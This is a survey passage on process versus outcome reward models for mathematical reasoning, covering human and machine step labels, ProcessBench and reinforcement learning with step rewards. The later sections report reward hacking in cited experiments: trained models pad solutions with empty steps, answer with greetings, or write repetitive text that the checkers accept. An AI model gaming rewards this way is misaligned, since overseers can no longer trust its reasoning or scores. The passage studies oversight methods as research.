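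Lightman and colleagues also tested their large reward models on recent exams, which the underlying model could not have seen in training. The paper's text gives 224 questions, but the counts for the separate exams add up to 234. With 100 solutions per question, the PRM got 72.9 percent right, the ORM 63.8 percent and majority voting 61.3 percent. The PRM did best on every exam, but its lead over the ORM ranged from about 18 points in calculus to 4 on the AMC, a school maths competition. The ORM did worse than majority voting in calculus, chemistry and physics, so part of the PRM's large overall lead reflects a weak ORM.

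### Reconciling the two results

Lightman and colleagues attributed the disagreement with DeepMind to the amount of step feedback. In their smaller experiment, a reward model trained on a few step labels performed about as well as one trained on many outcome labels, and the model trained on step labels did better when both kinds were plentiful. DeepMind had step labels on 1,560 solutions, while OpenAI had them on 75,000, about 48 times as many.

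This explanation is plausible, but the studies also differed in their models and problems, and no one varied these separately. The OpenAI group argued that model size was not the reason, since its small models also benefited from step labels, but it did not rule out problem difficulty. Grade-school arithmetic is easy to check, so DeepMind's ORM may have learned to check steps on its own, in which case human step labels would have helped less. DeepMind also built its PRM from the ORM, which would have narrowed the gap between them.

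The papers even differ in how they describe the data behind the DeepMind result. Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision had matched outcome supervision with less data, while Uesato and colleagues emphasized that outcome supervision needed fewer labels from people. Both descriptions are defensible because the ORM learned from about 680,000 solutions, 96 for each training problem, but an answer key graded them, while people had to read all 1,560 solutions for the PRM.

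In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model as a PRM on OpenAI's PRM800K labels. When this PRM was used to choose among eight solutions to each problem, its accuracy averaged 64.9 percent across seven benchmarks, slightly below the 66.2 percent from majority voting. But it was better at finding the first wrong step than PRMs the group had trained on larger sets of machine-made labels.

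Zhang and colleagues blamed best-of-N testing, which counts a choice as correct if the final answer is right, however bad the reasoning. A strict PRM can therefore score lower because it rejects badly reasoned solutions with correct answers, while a lenient one can score higher because it accepts them. The experiment used a much smaller pool of solutions than OpenAI's, written by a different model, so it was not a replication. But it gives a good reason not to treat accuracy in choosing answers as a measure of oversight. Alibaba's PRM was also far from reliable at finding errors. It found the first error in 48 percent of flawed solutions to MATH problems and in 30 percent on a harder benchmark, Omni-MATH.

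### The claim of a negative alignment tax

Lightman and colleagues wrote that their results showed a negative alignment tax. OpenAI's announcement added "at least in the math domain", and both the paper and the announcement acknowledged that the result might not generalize. Subtracting the PRM's score from the ORM's gives a tax of −5.8 points on MATH and −9.1 on the recent exams. In DeepMind's results, the tax was close to zero: −0.7 points when the reward models only chose among the imitation model's solutions, and +0.2 when they also guided its training.

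This subtraction measures an alignment tax only if process supervision is safer, which OpenAI's experiment did not test. The researchers graded the chosen solutions by their final answers alone, so they did not measure how often the PRM chose a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. They also did not use the PRM for reinforcement learning or measure deception, manipulation or any other unsafe behaviour.

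Critics on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, made much the same objection. One argued that the experiments were about improving capabilities and were connected to safety only by analogy. Another asked what an unaligned chain of thought would look like in a maths problem. A third expressed sarcastic shock that more careful human feedback had produced a better result. The third critic has a point, because step labels contain more information than a verdict on the answer, and that extra information can explain the better performance without any reference to safety.

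In DeepMind's data, the model that imitated human solutions had a lower trace error rate than the outcome-supervised model, 11.4 percent against 19.8, with no loss of accuracy. This result is some evidence that a process-based method can make written reasoning more trustworthy, at least on grade-school problems.

Mang and colleagues later found a similar combination on much harder problems. They trained a small model with a reward that graded its whole solution against a rubric written for each problem, and compared it with the same model trained on final answers. On a 2024 competition, the share of problems for which the model produced at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7 to 62.6 percent. Miracle steps became 71 percent less common. This shows that rewarding sound reasoning can improve accuracy and soundness together, although the reward came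 from a rubric for the whole solution rather than human labels on each step.

Neither result fully supports OpenAI's claim. DeepMind's clearest reduction in trace error came from imitation, and its ORM did about as well as its PRM, so the safety benefit did not depend on the human step labels OpenAI recommended. Low trace error also means only that the written steps are correct, not that they reflect how the model reached the answer.

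Whether an alignment tax can be negative is also disputed. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a LessWrong post written soon after OpenAI released o1, treats that model as the strongest evidence that rewarding each step improves both capability and alignment. It cites a fourfold improvement on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But OpenAI has not published how it trained o1, so nobody outside the company can tell whether step rewards caused the improvement. A commenter objected that a developer who used the same technique purely for capability would do at least as well, so the tax could never be lower than zero. The authors replied that some techniques inherently improve both, and gave training on human preferences as their best example.

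The commenter's definition is more useful for process supervision. OpenAI's annotators judged whether a step was correct and helped solve the problem. They applied no separate safety standard that a developer could remove to gain performance. The safety benefit was supposed to come from having people make the judgements, but a developer who cared only about maths scores could keep scoring steps without using people to judge them.

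In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Steven Byrnes predicted that process-based supervision would carry "a very big alignment tax" once AI systems became capable enough for their alignment to be a serious concern. He was writing about approving a system's actions in advance, not about scoring maths solutions, so OpenAI's results do not contradict him. The annotators in both the OpenAI and DeepMind experiments could check the steps they were reading, and DeepMind's also had a correct solution beside them. The trade-off would be different for a system that did better by taking steps its supervisors could not follow.

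## Experiments with step labels produced by machines

Few research groups could afford human step labels on OpenAI's scale. About half a year after OpenAI released its study, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labelled steps using only a language model and an answer key. Other groups soon adopted the approach, which made PRMs much cheaper to build but also changed what a step label means, and therefore what a PRM learns.

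### Labels from continuations

Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". They took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to evaluate a position by playing on from it many times.

Two small models first wrote 15 solutions each to every problem in the GSM8K and MATH training sets. Another model, the completer, then took each solution up to a given step and finished it eight times, and a program compared the eight final answers with the answer key. These results determine the step's label, without anyone reading the step. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is "correct" if at least one does and "incorrect" otherwise. For example, if 2 of the 8 continuations reach the right answer, the step gets a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of "correct".

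The procedure yielded about 440,000 labelled solutions. The researchers trained their PRM on the hard labels, mainly for convenience. Its two outputs stood for "has potential" and "no potential", which are more accurate names than "correct" and "incorrect".

The PRM worked well for its time. When it chose among 256 solutions that a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model wrote to each of 500 MATH problems, it got 44.5 percent right, compared with 40.4 percent for an ORM and 39.4 percent for majority voting. The gaps were smaller with a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where the PRM got 47.0 percent, the ORM 45.3 percent and majority voting 45.4 percent. The PRM's lead over the ORM was smaller on GSM8K than on MATH, which fits the earlier disagreement between DeepMind and OpenAI. The group also used the step scores as a training reward, which improved results on both datasets.

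Their PRM was better at choosing answers to MATH problems than one trained on OpenAI's human labels. But it had about four times as much training data, and its training solutions came from models like the ones being tested, whereas OpenAI's came from GPT-4. Because of these differences, which the group pointed out, the comparison doesn't show that rollout labels are better than human ones.

### Searching for the first error

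Labelling every step this way is cheap compared with hiring annotators, but it still takes a lot of computing, with 128 continuations needed for a solution in 16 pieces. In 2024 Luo and colleagues at Google reduced the computing needed with an algorithm called OmegaPRM, which looks only for the first error.

The algorithm takes a solution with a wrong final answer and generates eight continuations from its midpoint. If any of them reaches the right answer, the algorithm treats the first half as sound and searches the second half. If none does, it searches the first half. For a solution in 16 pieces, it might test after piece 8 and succeed, test after piece 12 and fail, and then test after pieces 10 and 11. These four tests locate the error with 32 continuations.

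OmegaPRM also keeps the continuations, many of which end in wrong answers of their own. Each of those is a new flawed solution that shares its opening with the old one, so the solutions to a problem form a tree, and the algorithm can search any branch for its first error. It ranks the branches partly by this quantity:

0.5^(1 − m) × 0.9^(length / 500)

Here m is the share of continuations from the branch's starting point that reached the right answer, and length is the number of tokens in the branch. A wrong continuation of 500 tokens scores about 0.76 if three quarters of the continuations from the same point succeeded, but only 0.49 if one in eight did. The search adds a bonus for less explored parts of the tree. The ranking favours failures that began from a promising position, much as OpenAI's researchers had looked for convincing wrong solutions.

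With the same computing budget, labelling every step produced 200,000 training examples and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, of which the group kept 1.5 million.

In the main result, Gemini Pro's success rate on 500 MATH problems rose from 51 to 69.4 percent. Most of the gain came from sampling 64 solutions and taking a vote, which reached 67.2 percent without a reward model. Weighting the votes by OmegaPRM's scores added 2.2 points, while weighting them by a PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels added 0.4. For Gemma 2, a smaller Google model, the vote alone reached 54.7 percent, compared with 58.2 when weighted by OmegaPRM and 57.2 when weighted by the human-label PRM. OmegaPRM led the human-label PRM by nine problems with Gemini Pro and five with Gemma 2, and either difference could be due to chance.

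Luo and colleagues let any run of tokens count as a step and made each step about a sixteenth as long as an average solution. They suspected that a PRM did not need steps that made sense on their own. Such steps suited automatic labeling because a completer can continue from any point, whereas a human annotator would struggle to judge a step that stops in the middle of an equation.

*MM-PRM* (2025) applied OmegaPRM's search to 10,000 school maths problems with images, producing about 747,000 step labels. Using a PRM trained on these labels to choose among 16 solutions per problem raised accuracy on a set of similar problems from 33.9 to 42.8 percent.

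All three methods need an answer key. Luo and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that human supervision is still necessary and that their method would need adapting before it could handle open-ended tasks. Ought had originally wanted process supervision for such tasks. In these pipelines, people still supply the problems and answers, but they no longer specify what good reasoning looks like.

### What a rollout label measures

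A human step label records a person's judgment of the step itself, while a rollout label measures how well a particular model does when it continues from that step. The two usually agree, because sound steps help the model reach the right answer, but a sound step can get a low rollout label and an unsound step can get a high one.

Suppose a problem asks how many pencils remain after someone takes 5 from three boxes of 14. A solution wrongly begins "3 × 14 = 52". Six of the completer's eight continuations subtract 5 from 52 and answer 47. The other two check the multiplication, replace 52 with 42 and correctly answer 37. Because the completer repaired the mistake in those two, the step gets a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of "correct", and the PRM learns to rate "3 × 14 = 52" as correct.

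Sometimes a continuation reaches the right answer without repairing the wrong step. In the earlier example of a problem that asks for |x|, almost any sensible continuation of a solution that wrongly finds x = −5 will reach the right answer, so the wrong step could get a soft label close to 1.

The opposite error happens on hard problems, where a sound step may leave more work than the completer can do. If the completer succeeds from that point one time in ten, the chance that all eight continuations fail is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, and the sound step would then get the hard label "incorrect". More continuations make this less likely, but they also make wrong steps more likely to be labeled "correct". A wrong step that the completer can repair one time in ten gets that label 34 percent of the time with four continuations, 57 percent with eight and 81 percent with sixteen.

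Wang and colleagues checked their labels by judging 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four continuations, the hard labels matched the human judgements 86 percent of the time. Agreement fell with more continuations, which they attributed to false positives. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human judgements as the number of continuations grew, but PRMs trained on either kind of label performed about equally well.

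The 86 percent figure also comes from favourable conditions. The problems were at grade-school level, where right answers seldom rest on bad steps, and the completer had trained on those questions. When the researchers removed the 160 questions from a completer's training data, its labels became much worse. They concluded that a completer should learn the questions in advance. That may well help on easy problems, where the main danger is that the completer can't finish, but a completer that has memorised an answer can also reach it from a bad step.

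Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba argue that training on rollout labels produces a value model, which predicts future success, whereas a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct. *MM-PRM* treats the same property as an advantage and prefers soft labels because they also reflect the problem's difficulty and the completer's uncertainty. That is reasonable if the aim is to choose good answers, but it is a defect for oversight because a low score may mean only that the problem is hard.

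### Measuring the gap

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also from Alibaba, supplied the human judgements of steps needed to test whether PRMs can find the bad ones. It has 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems ranging from GSM8K through MATH to two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, a model has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The group presented the benchmark as a contribution to scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check. The safety rationale therefore survived in some of the later work on step scoring.

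The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics but hesitated over problems they did not know how to solve, until the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators first checked each solution, with up to two more added if they disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30 percent of solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators had all agreed on only 48 percent. Human step labels are a better standard than rollouts, but on hard problems they are expensive and difficult to determine.

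Among solutions with the right final answer, the share with at least one wrong step was 3.5 percent on GSM8K, 18.8 percent on MATH, 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH. This trace error rose with difficulty for every model that wrote solutions. The models date from 2024 or earlier and some were very small, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. But the pattern casts doubt on rollout labels. On the hardest problems, about half of the successful solutions contained a mistake, so a continuation that reaches the right answer is weak evidence that the steps before it were sound. Zheng and colleagues add that the labels depend on the model that writes the continuations and may not carry over to solutions by other models.

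The benchmark's score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on error-free ones, averaged over the four problem sets. A PRM that approves everything scores zero. The public PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored 31.5, and the best of the other public PRMs scored 42.1. A PRM that the group trained on OpenAI's human labels scored 56.5.

Zhang and colleagues then compared sources of step labels more directly. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from each source and tested how well each version chose among eight solutions and performed on ProcessBench.

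| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Accuracy in choosing among 8 | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Alibaba's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgements (Alibaba's data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (OpenAI's data) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

For the versions trained on Alibaba's own data and OpenAI's, the ranking by choosing answers is the exact reverse of the ranking by finding errors. The differences in choosing answers are small, and majority voting beat all four versions, but the differences in finding errors are large. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Alibaba's rollouts located the first error in only 12 percent of flawed solutions and passed only 54 percent of sound ones. Both results would be expected if repairable mistakes had been labeled correct in its training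 data and sound steps on hard problems had been labeled wrong.

The clearest failure was on solutions that had a right answer but contained a wrong step. ProcessBench has 259 of these from Omni-MATH. The version trained on Math-Shepherd's rollouts identified the error in 1.2 percent of them, compared with 28.2 percent for the version trained on human labels. This measure matters most for safety, and on it the machine-produced labels removed nearly all of the benefit of process supervision.

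The group also found signs that PRMs were turning back into outcome models. In more than 40 percent of solutions, four public PRMs, including one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually states the answer. The product and the minimum of the step scores both depend heavily on the lowest one, so these PRMs were often choosing solutions by how the answer looked. For PRMs trained on rollouts, using the last score alone worked better than combining the scores of all the steps. One of Alibaba's ORMs scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, higher than several PRMs, which recalls DeepMind's ORM that had learned to check steps.

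Zhang and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter language model, rather than human annotators, to check every step. They kept a solution only if the model and the rollouts placed the first error at the same step. In an early trial, this filter kept about 40 percent of the data, and a PRM trained on that portion found errors about as well as one trained on all of the language model's labels. The PRMs they eventually released scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels.

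Labels made by machines can therefore produce a PRM that matches expert judgement better than one trained on human labels, at least when there are many more machine labels. The improvement came from checking whether each step was sound, as OpenAI's annotators had, as well as whether it led to the answer. The judge's standard of soundness came from its training and the researchers' instructions, and ProcessBench provided a human standard for testing the result. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) gives further evidence that the source of the labels matters. In its ProcessBench comparison, a PRM trained on pseudo-labels (automatic guesses at the step labels) scored very low, and Alibaba's PRM did best overall.

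### Judging steps without training on step labels

Prompted language models with no special training as PRMs also did well on ProcessBench. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, far above any PRM in Zheng and colleagues' test. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported scores for two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which they describe as trained with reinforcement learning but without step supervision. R1 scored 83.5 and QwQ 83.7, while the best dedicated PRM, Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter model, scored 78.3.

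The comparison somewhat favors the reasoning model, which can write a long critique before it gives a verdict, whereas these PRMs have to score each step immediately. Anyone who wants a step checker can still choose the reasoning model, regardless of why it performs better.

To see whether reinforcement learning was responsible, Feng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on maths problems and tested it during training. Its ProcessBench score rose together with its accuracy at solving problems, and often rose earlier. In a similar experiment in *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning on final answers raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new problems from 30.0 to 47.5 percent, but its ProcessBench score fell from 74.3 to 71.2. The different starting models may explain the disagreement. Feng and colleagues began with a base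 model, which had much to learn about reasoning at length and following instructions, while the model in the later study could already judge steps fairly well. If so, training on final answers brings out a model's ability to check steps but stops improving it after a certain point.

A model's ability to judge steps also depends on whether it can solve the problem. R1 judged 82 percent of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 69 percent when it could not. Some of that gap must come from difficulty, since problems that are harder to solve are also harder to check. Either way, a model judges steps least reliably on the problems where people would most want help.

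The same study tested whether a PRM could improve the answers of these stronger models. Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter PRM chose among up to 64 solutions from R1 or QwQ to problems from three recent competitions. At 64 solutions, it did exactly as well as majority voting for both models on all three. The tests were small, with one problem worth more than three percentage points, so they could easily miss a modest benefit. But they showed no sign of the clear advantage OpenAI had found with GPT-4 in 2023.

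Having each model judge its own solutions worked slightly better. QwQ reached 90.0 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American competition, against 86.7 percent for voting, a difference of one problem out of 30. On hard problems, the models accepted far too many of their own wrong solutions. On one such problem, QwQ accepted 55 of its 64 solutions, of which 2 were correct. R1 accepted 39 of its own, and 10 of those were correct.

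If these results hold up, developers who want only right answers have little reason to train a separate PRM for a strong reasoning model. The training that Feng and colleagues describe uses no human judgements of individual steps. The models' standard of good reasoning comes from human writing and from whatever reasoning led to rewarded answers. Only ProcessBench's annotators showed that this standard mostly agrees with expert opinion.

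### Removing the answer key

Two groups in 2026 also did without the answer key. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) took their labels from a language model's probabilities. They put a plus or minus sign after each step and recorded the probability the model gave each sign. Suppose the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after the first step, 0.8 after the second and 0.3 after the third. The probability of a first error at step three is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. The probability of no error is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.22, and a first error at step one and a first error at step two are each less likely still. The method therefore favours step three.

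The group scored several solutions together, so that each solution and its proposed step labels served as an example for the next. They then trained a PRM to propose error positions that did well under this joint score. The score could become very high when the PRM placed the error at the same position in every solution in a batch, whether or not that was correct, so the researchers added a correction.

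On ProcessBench the PRM averaged about 48, compared with 37 when the same language model scored each solution separately. The PRM's average was above the 40.1 that Zhang and colleagues got from rollouts and below the 56.5 from human labels, although the base models differed. When used to choose among eight solutions, the PRM scored 60.1 percent, and nine supervised PRMs scored between 60.0 and 60.8. This second test is a poor guide to the quality of any of these PRMs, because it can't separate them even though they differ so much in quality.

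Gadetsky and colleagues concede that their PRM may be worse than the best supervised ones at locating errors, but they argue that it is competitive in settings "where PRMs actually provide value", namely choosing answers and supplying a training reward. This reflects a shift in the purpose of PRMs away from locating errors, which is what a human overseer would need them to do.

No person judges steps or answers in this method, so if the language model is wrong about whether one step follows from another, nothing in the training will correct it. Human judgement still influenced the data, because the solutions came from OpenAI's PRM800K, without their labels, and OpenAI had selected most of those solutions using an answer key and a PRM trained on human labels.

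Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues replaced the answer key with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, wrote a proof of each theorem in one attempt, giving every step in both ordinary mathematical prose and Lean's formal language. The model never saw Lean's output, because it would have used it to fix the mistakes the researchers wanted to collect. Lean checked the formal steps in order, and the researchers labeled every step before the first failure as correct and the failing step and all later ones as incorrect. They then trained verifiers, models that reason before labeling each step, on the prose alone.

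The weak point is the match between the prose and formal versions of a step. Lean can reject a formal step for a syntax error when the mathematics is fine, so a second model call had to separate these failures from real errors. In an audit with Claude Opus 5 as the judge, it disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed the types of failure that came mostly from the formal language, which left 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 step labels. In each of the two most common remaining error types, the judge still considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. When Lean accepts a step, the label is about as reliable as a label can be, provided that the prose matches the formal version, but the negative labels are still noisy.

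With the same training procedure, a small verifier trained on these labels beat one trained on OpenAI's human labels on four of five benchmarks. On Hard2Verify, a test built from difficult open-ended proofs, it scored 72.8 against 63.1. It lost on ProcessBench, 74.9 to 83.0. The researchers say this is because OpenAI's data resembles ProcessBench's short solutions and because Lean and ProcessBench's annotators treat gaps differently. Lean rejects a step whose justification is missing, while the annotators counted a gap as an error only if it made the solution invalid. The two verifiers also trained on different kinds of text, one on proofs and the other on short answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels' source.

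The advantage was modest in practical use. When the verifier chose among 16 proofs of olympiad-level problems, it picked a correct one 35.9 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for a random choice and 33.2 percent for the verifier trained on human labels. The verifier trained on human labels accepted about 79 percent of all proofs, though human graders had marked only 30 percent as correct.

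This method still relies on a human standard, because people wrote Lean's rules and the library of definitions it uses, and anyone can inspect them. A step passes only if it follows from the earlier ones, so reaching the right result by luck earns no credit. But no person read the proofs, and even the audit used a model as its judge. The work was also connected to safety through a grant funded by the UK AI Security Institute, which supported two of the researchers. The researchers suggest that verifiers like theirs could eventually give feedback on proofs too hard for people to check or label step by step.

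## Experiments that used step scores as a training reward

Researchers tested most of the PRMs described so far by having them rank finished solutions. Using a PRM to supply the training reward is harder for three reasons. Training reinforces any flaw in the scores, and the model being trained can drift towards kinds of text that were absent from the PRM's own training data. The baseline is also harder to beat, because on maths problems a program can compare every final answer with the key, and a PRM is useful only if its scores improve on that check.

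### DeepSeekMath and GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced GRPO, the algorithm that compares each solution with others written for the same problem. An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), also trains a value model to predict, at each token, how much reward is still to come. The value model is usually about as large as the main model and is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the end. GRPO has no value model and instead uses the average reward of the solutions to the same problem to estimate the expected reward.

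DeepSeekMath tested GRPO with outcome rewards, where a reward model scores each solution as a whole, and with process rewards, where a PRM scores every step of every solution in the group. For process rewards, the algorithm adjusts each step score by subtracting the average of all the group's step scores and dividing by their standard deviation. A token's weight is the sum of the adjusted scores from its own step to the end of the solution.

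If the average step score in a group is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a step that scores 0.9 counts as +1 and a step that scores 0.3 counts as −2. If a solution's three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the tokens in the first step get a weight of 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, those in the second get 1 − 2 = −1, and those in the third get −2. The bad step gets most of the penalty, as step feedback is meant to ensure. But the weights also depend on the number of steps. In the same group, the first step of a solution with four steps at 0.9 would get +4, and the first step of a solution with eight such steps would get +8.

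The researchers labelled steps with rollouts, following Math-Shepherd's method. When they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model, process rewards gave better results than outcome rewards on two benchmarks. They showed the gap in training curves but did not state its size. Performance rose further when they retrained the reward model on the main model's latest solutions, especially the first time.

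This result was encouraging, but the outcome version had also used a learned reward model, trained to predict whether answers were right, instead of checking the answers directly. The experiment therefore showed that one learned reward model was better than another, but not whether a PRM could add anything to a verifiable reward. The paper expressed caution about trusting rewards and noted that about 20 percent of the annotations in OpenAI's PRM800K were wrong.

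### Models that learned to write filler

Later in 2024, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues) used the stronger baseline. Its starting model, Alibaba's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, solved 24.9 percent of MATH test problems. Training with a verifiable reward alone raised this to 30.6 percent. Adding an ORM's score to the reward made no difference, presumably because an ORM only estimates what the answer check already establishes. Adding a PRM's step scores cut the result to 11.2 percent after one pass through the training data, less than half the model's score before this training.

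The researchers used a standard PRM, trained on rollout labels with eight continuations per step, and they stress that such models do well at choosing answers. But the training reward was the sum of the step scores, so any step with a positive score raised it. One problem was to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The model wrote steps that contained no mathematics, only "Understand pattern", "Establish formula" and "Solve", and the PRM scored them between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were single words and an emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total reached 146.42, while a correct final answer was worth 5 in the group's main experiments.

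OpenAI had said that rewarding correct steps trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. Here, training on step scores produced text that no one would, though OpenAI's prediction may hold if every step is scored correctly.

Some obvious fixes did not work. Normalizing the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* had, only postponed the collapse. Accuracy was 29.7 percent after two passes and 12.4 percent after five. The researchers also scored solutions that they had padded by hand. Neither a fixed penalty for each step nor dividing by the number of steps reliably stopped padding from raising the reward.

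Gao and colleagues proposed two changes that cap the reward a solution can get from its steps. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.3 gets −0.5. The model therefore can't increase its reward by adding more good steps, though bad steps still reduce it.

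The second, Delta, pays each step the difference between its own score and the next step's score. When these differences are added up, everything in the middle cancels:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + r₃ = r₁

The total reward from any step onwards is that step's own score plus the reward for a right answer, so adding steps later in the solution doesn't increase it. The last step gets no PRM reward because the answer check already covers it.

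With both changes, the small model reached 31.4 percent, compared with 30.6 percent when trained with the verifiable reward alone. The researchers repeated the comparison on six Alibaba models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When each model always chose its likeliest next token, adding the repaired step scores changed MATH accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points. When the models sampled their tokens at random, all six improved, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The paper's main table shows larger gains because it compares the trained models with their starting points. The smallest model gained 6.5 points by that measure, of which 5.7 came from the verifiable reward alone.

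The repairs stopped the damage, but the remaining benefit was small and may not have justified training a PRM.

### Adding up the scores or taking the lowest

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blamed the way reinforcement learning adds up step rewards. It normally values a step by the sum of all the rewards that follow it. But when people use a PRM to choose among solutions, they often judge each solution by its lowest step score, on the view that one bad step spoils the argument. Training therefore optimizes a different quantity from the one researchers used to test the PRM.

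If a solution's three steps score 0.6, 0.6 and −0.9, where a negative score marks a wrong step, the sum is 0.3. Adding five filler steps that score 0.6 each raises the sum to 3.3, although the error is still there and the solution is no nearer to the answer. The minimum stays at −0.9. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the same weakness differently, saying that a PRM's scores are imperfect and adding them up amplifies the mistakes.

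Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, gives the lowest step score to every step up to and including the worst one, and zero to every later step. In the example, the first three steps all get −0.9. Filler before the error would get the same penalty, and filler after it would get zero. To avoid rewriting the training code, the researchers multiply each step's score rᵢ by a weight proportional to e^(−rᵢ/T), where T is a small constant, and then add up the results as usual. They set T to 0.1, which gives the step at −0.9 more than 99.99 percent of the weight, so the sum is practically equal to the lowest score.

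They illustrate the difference with a nine-step solution from a real training run. The first three steps planned the solution, and the other six were a flawed attempt to carry out the plan. Under the sum, training made the planning steps more likely and the wrong steps less likely. Repeated over many solutions, this taught the model to plan without ever solving anything. Under the minimum, training made every step less likely, with the largest decrease for the first wrong step.

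The experiments used about 8,000 MATH problems and a PRM that the group had trained on OpenAI's human labels. One version of each model learned from the PRM's scores without an answer key, another from verifiable rewards only, and a third from both, with answers supplied for only a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Process reward only | Verifiable reward only | Both |
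|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |

The "process reward only" column is the most relevant to Ought's hope of training without an answer key. A model trained with rewards from a PRM, which had learned from human judgements of steps, did about as well as one trained with an answer key. The models that used process rewards also needed only about 30 percent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy. But these were maths problems, and OpenAI's annotators had known the right answers when they labelled the steps.

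The evidence for combining the rewards is a little weaker than the average gains suggest. For the 7-billion-parameter maths model, the combination beat the verifiable reward alone by 5 points on average. Nearly all of that gain came from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where the model trained with the combination solved 33 and the model trained with the verifiable reward alone solved 24. On the other four benchmarks, the average difference was about 0.6 points. The other two models gained 3.8 and 2.7 points on average, spread more evenly across the benchmarks. All of these figures come from the best version saved during each run, which tends to make a method with unstable runs look better than it is.

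When Cheng and colleagues added up the step scores in the usual way, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average had fallen to around 30 percent, well below where it had started. With the minimum score and no answer key, training went well until step 270, when the PRM's scores rose while the share of right answers dropped sharply. They saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone and concluded that hacking was inevitable in that setting, although a better formula could delay it.

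In the late failure, the model replied to maths problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A PRM of this type scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it cannot detect that a harmless opening line is the whole response. Another failure came from a different way of calculating the expected reward, which penalized solutions with many steps. The model responded by writing its whole solution as one very long step, which left no separate steps to score.

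Supplying answers for a tenth of the problems prevented these failures, but another occurred in a run that gave the process reward twice its usual weight. At step 361, some solutions with correct answers became long and highly repetitive. The checker accepted them, and the PRM, whose training data contained no such text, did not give them low scores. By step 365 the run had collapsed. The researchers tried giving repetitive solutions no reward, but the model then repeated itself in ways their detector missed.

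These experiments used human step labels, so labels estimated from rollouts can't be the only cause of the reward hacking. PRM800K's annotators judged steps from GPT-4's genuine attempts to solve problems and had no reason to label irrelevant text such as birthday greetings.

### Deriving step rewards from final answers

A PRM that falls behind the model can be retrained repeatedly, but human labeling is far too slow for that. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) estimate that rollout labels require about ten times as many samples as grading whole solutions. They also note that a correct step is hard to define, since a wrong step can help by ruling out an approach. Their method, PRIME, derives a reward for every token using only final answers.

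PRIME uses two copies of a language model as its judge. One of them, the reference, never changes. The other, the implicit PRM, keeps learning from graded solutions. The reward for a whole solution y compares the probabilities that the two copies give it:

R(y) = β × log [ P_PRM(y) / P_ref(y) ]

The constant β is set to 0.05. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−R)), turns R into a number between 0 and 1, and the implicit PRM is trained to make that number high for solutions with correct answers and low for the rest. So far, this is an ordinary ORM except for the unusual form of its score.

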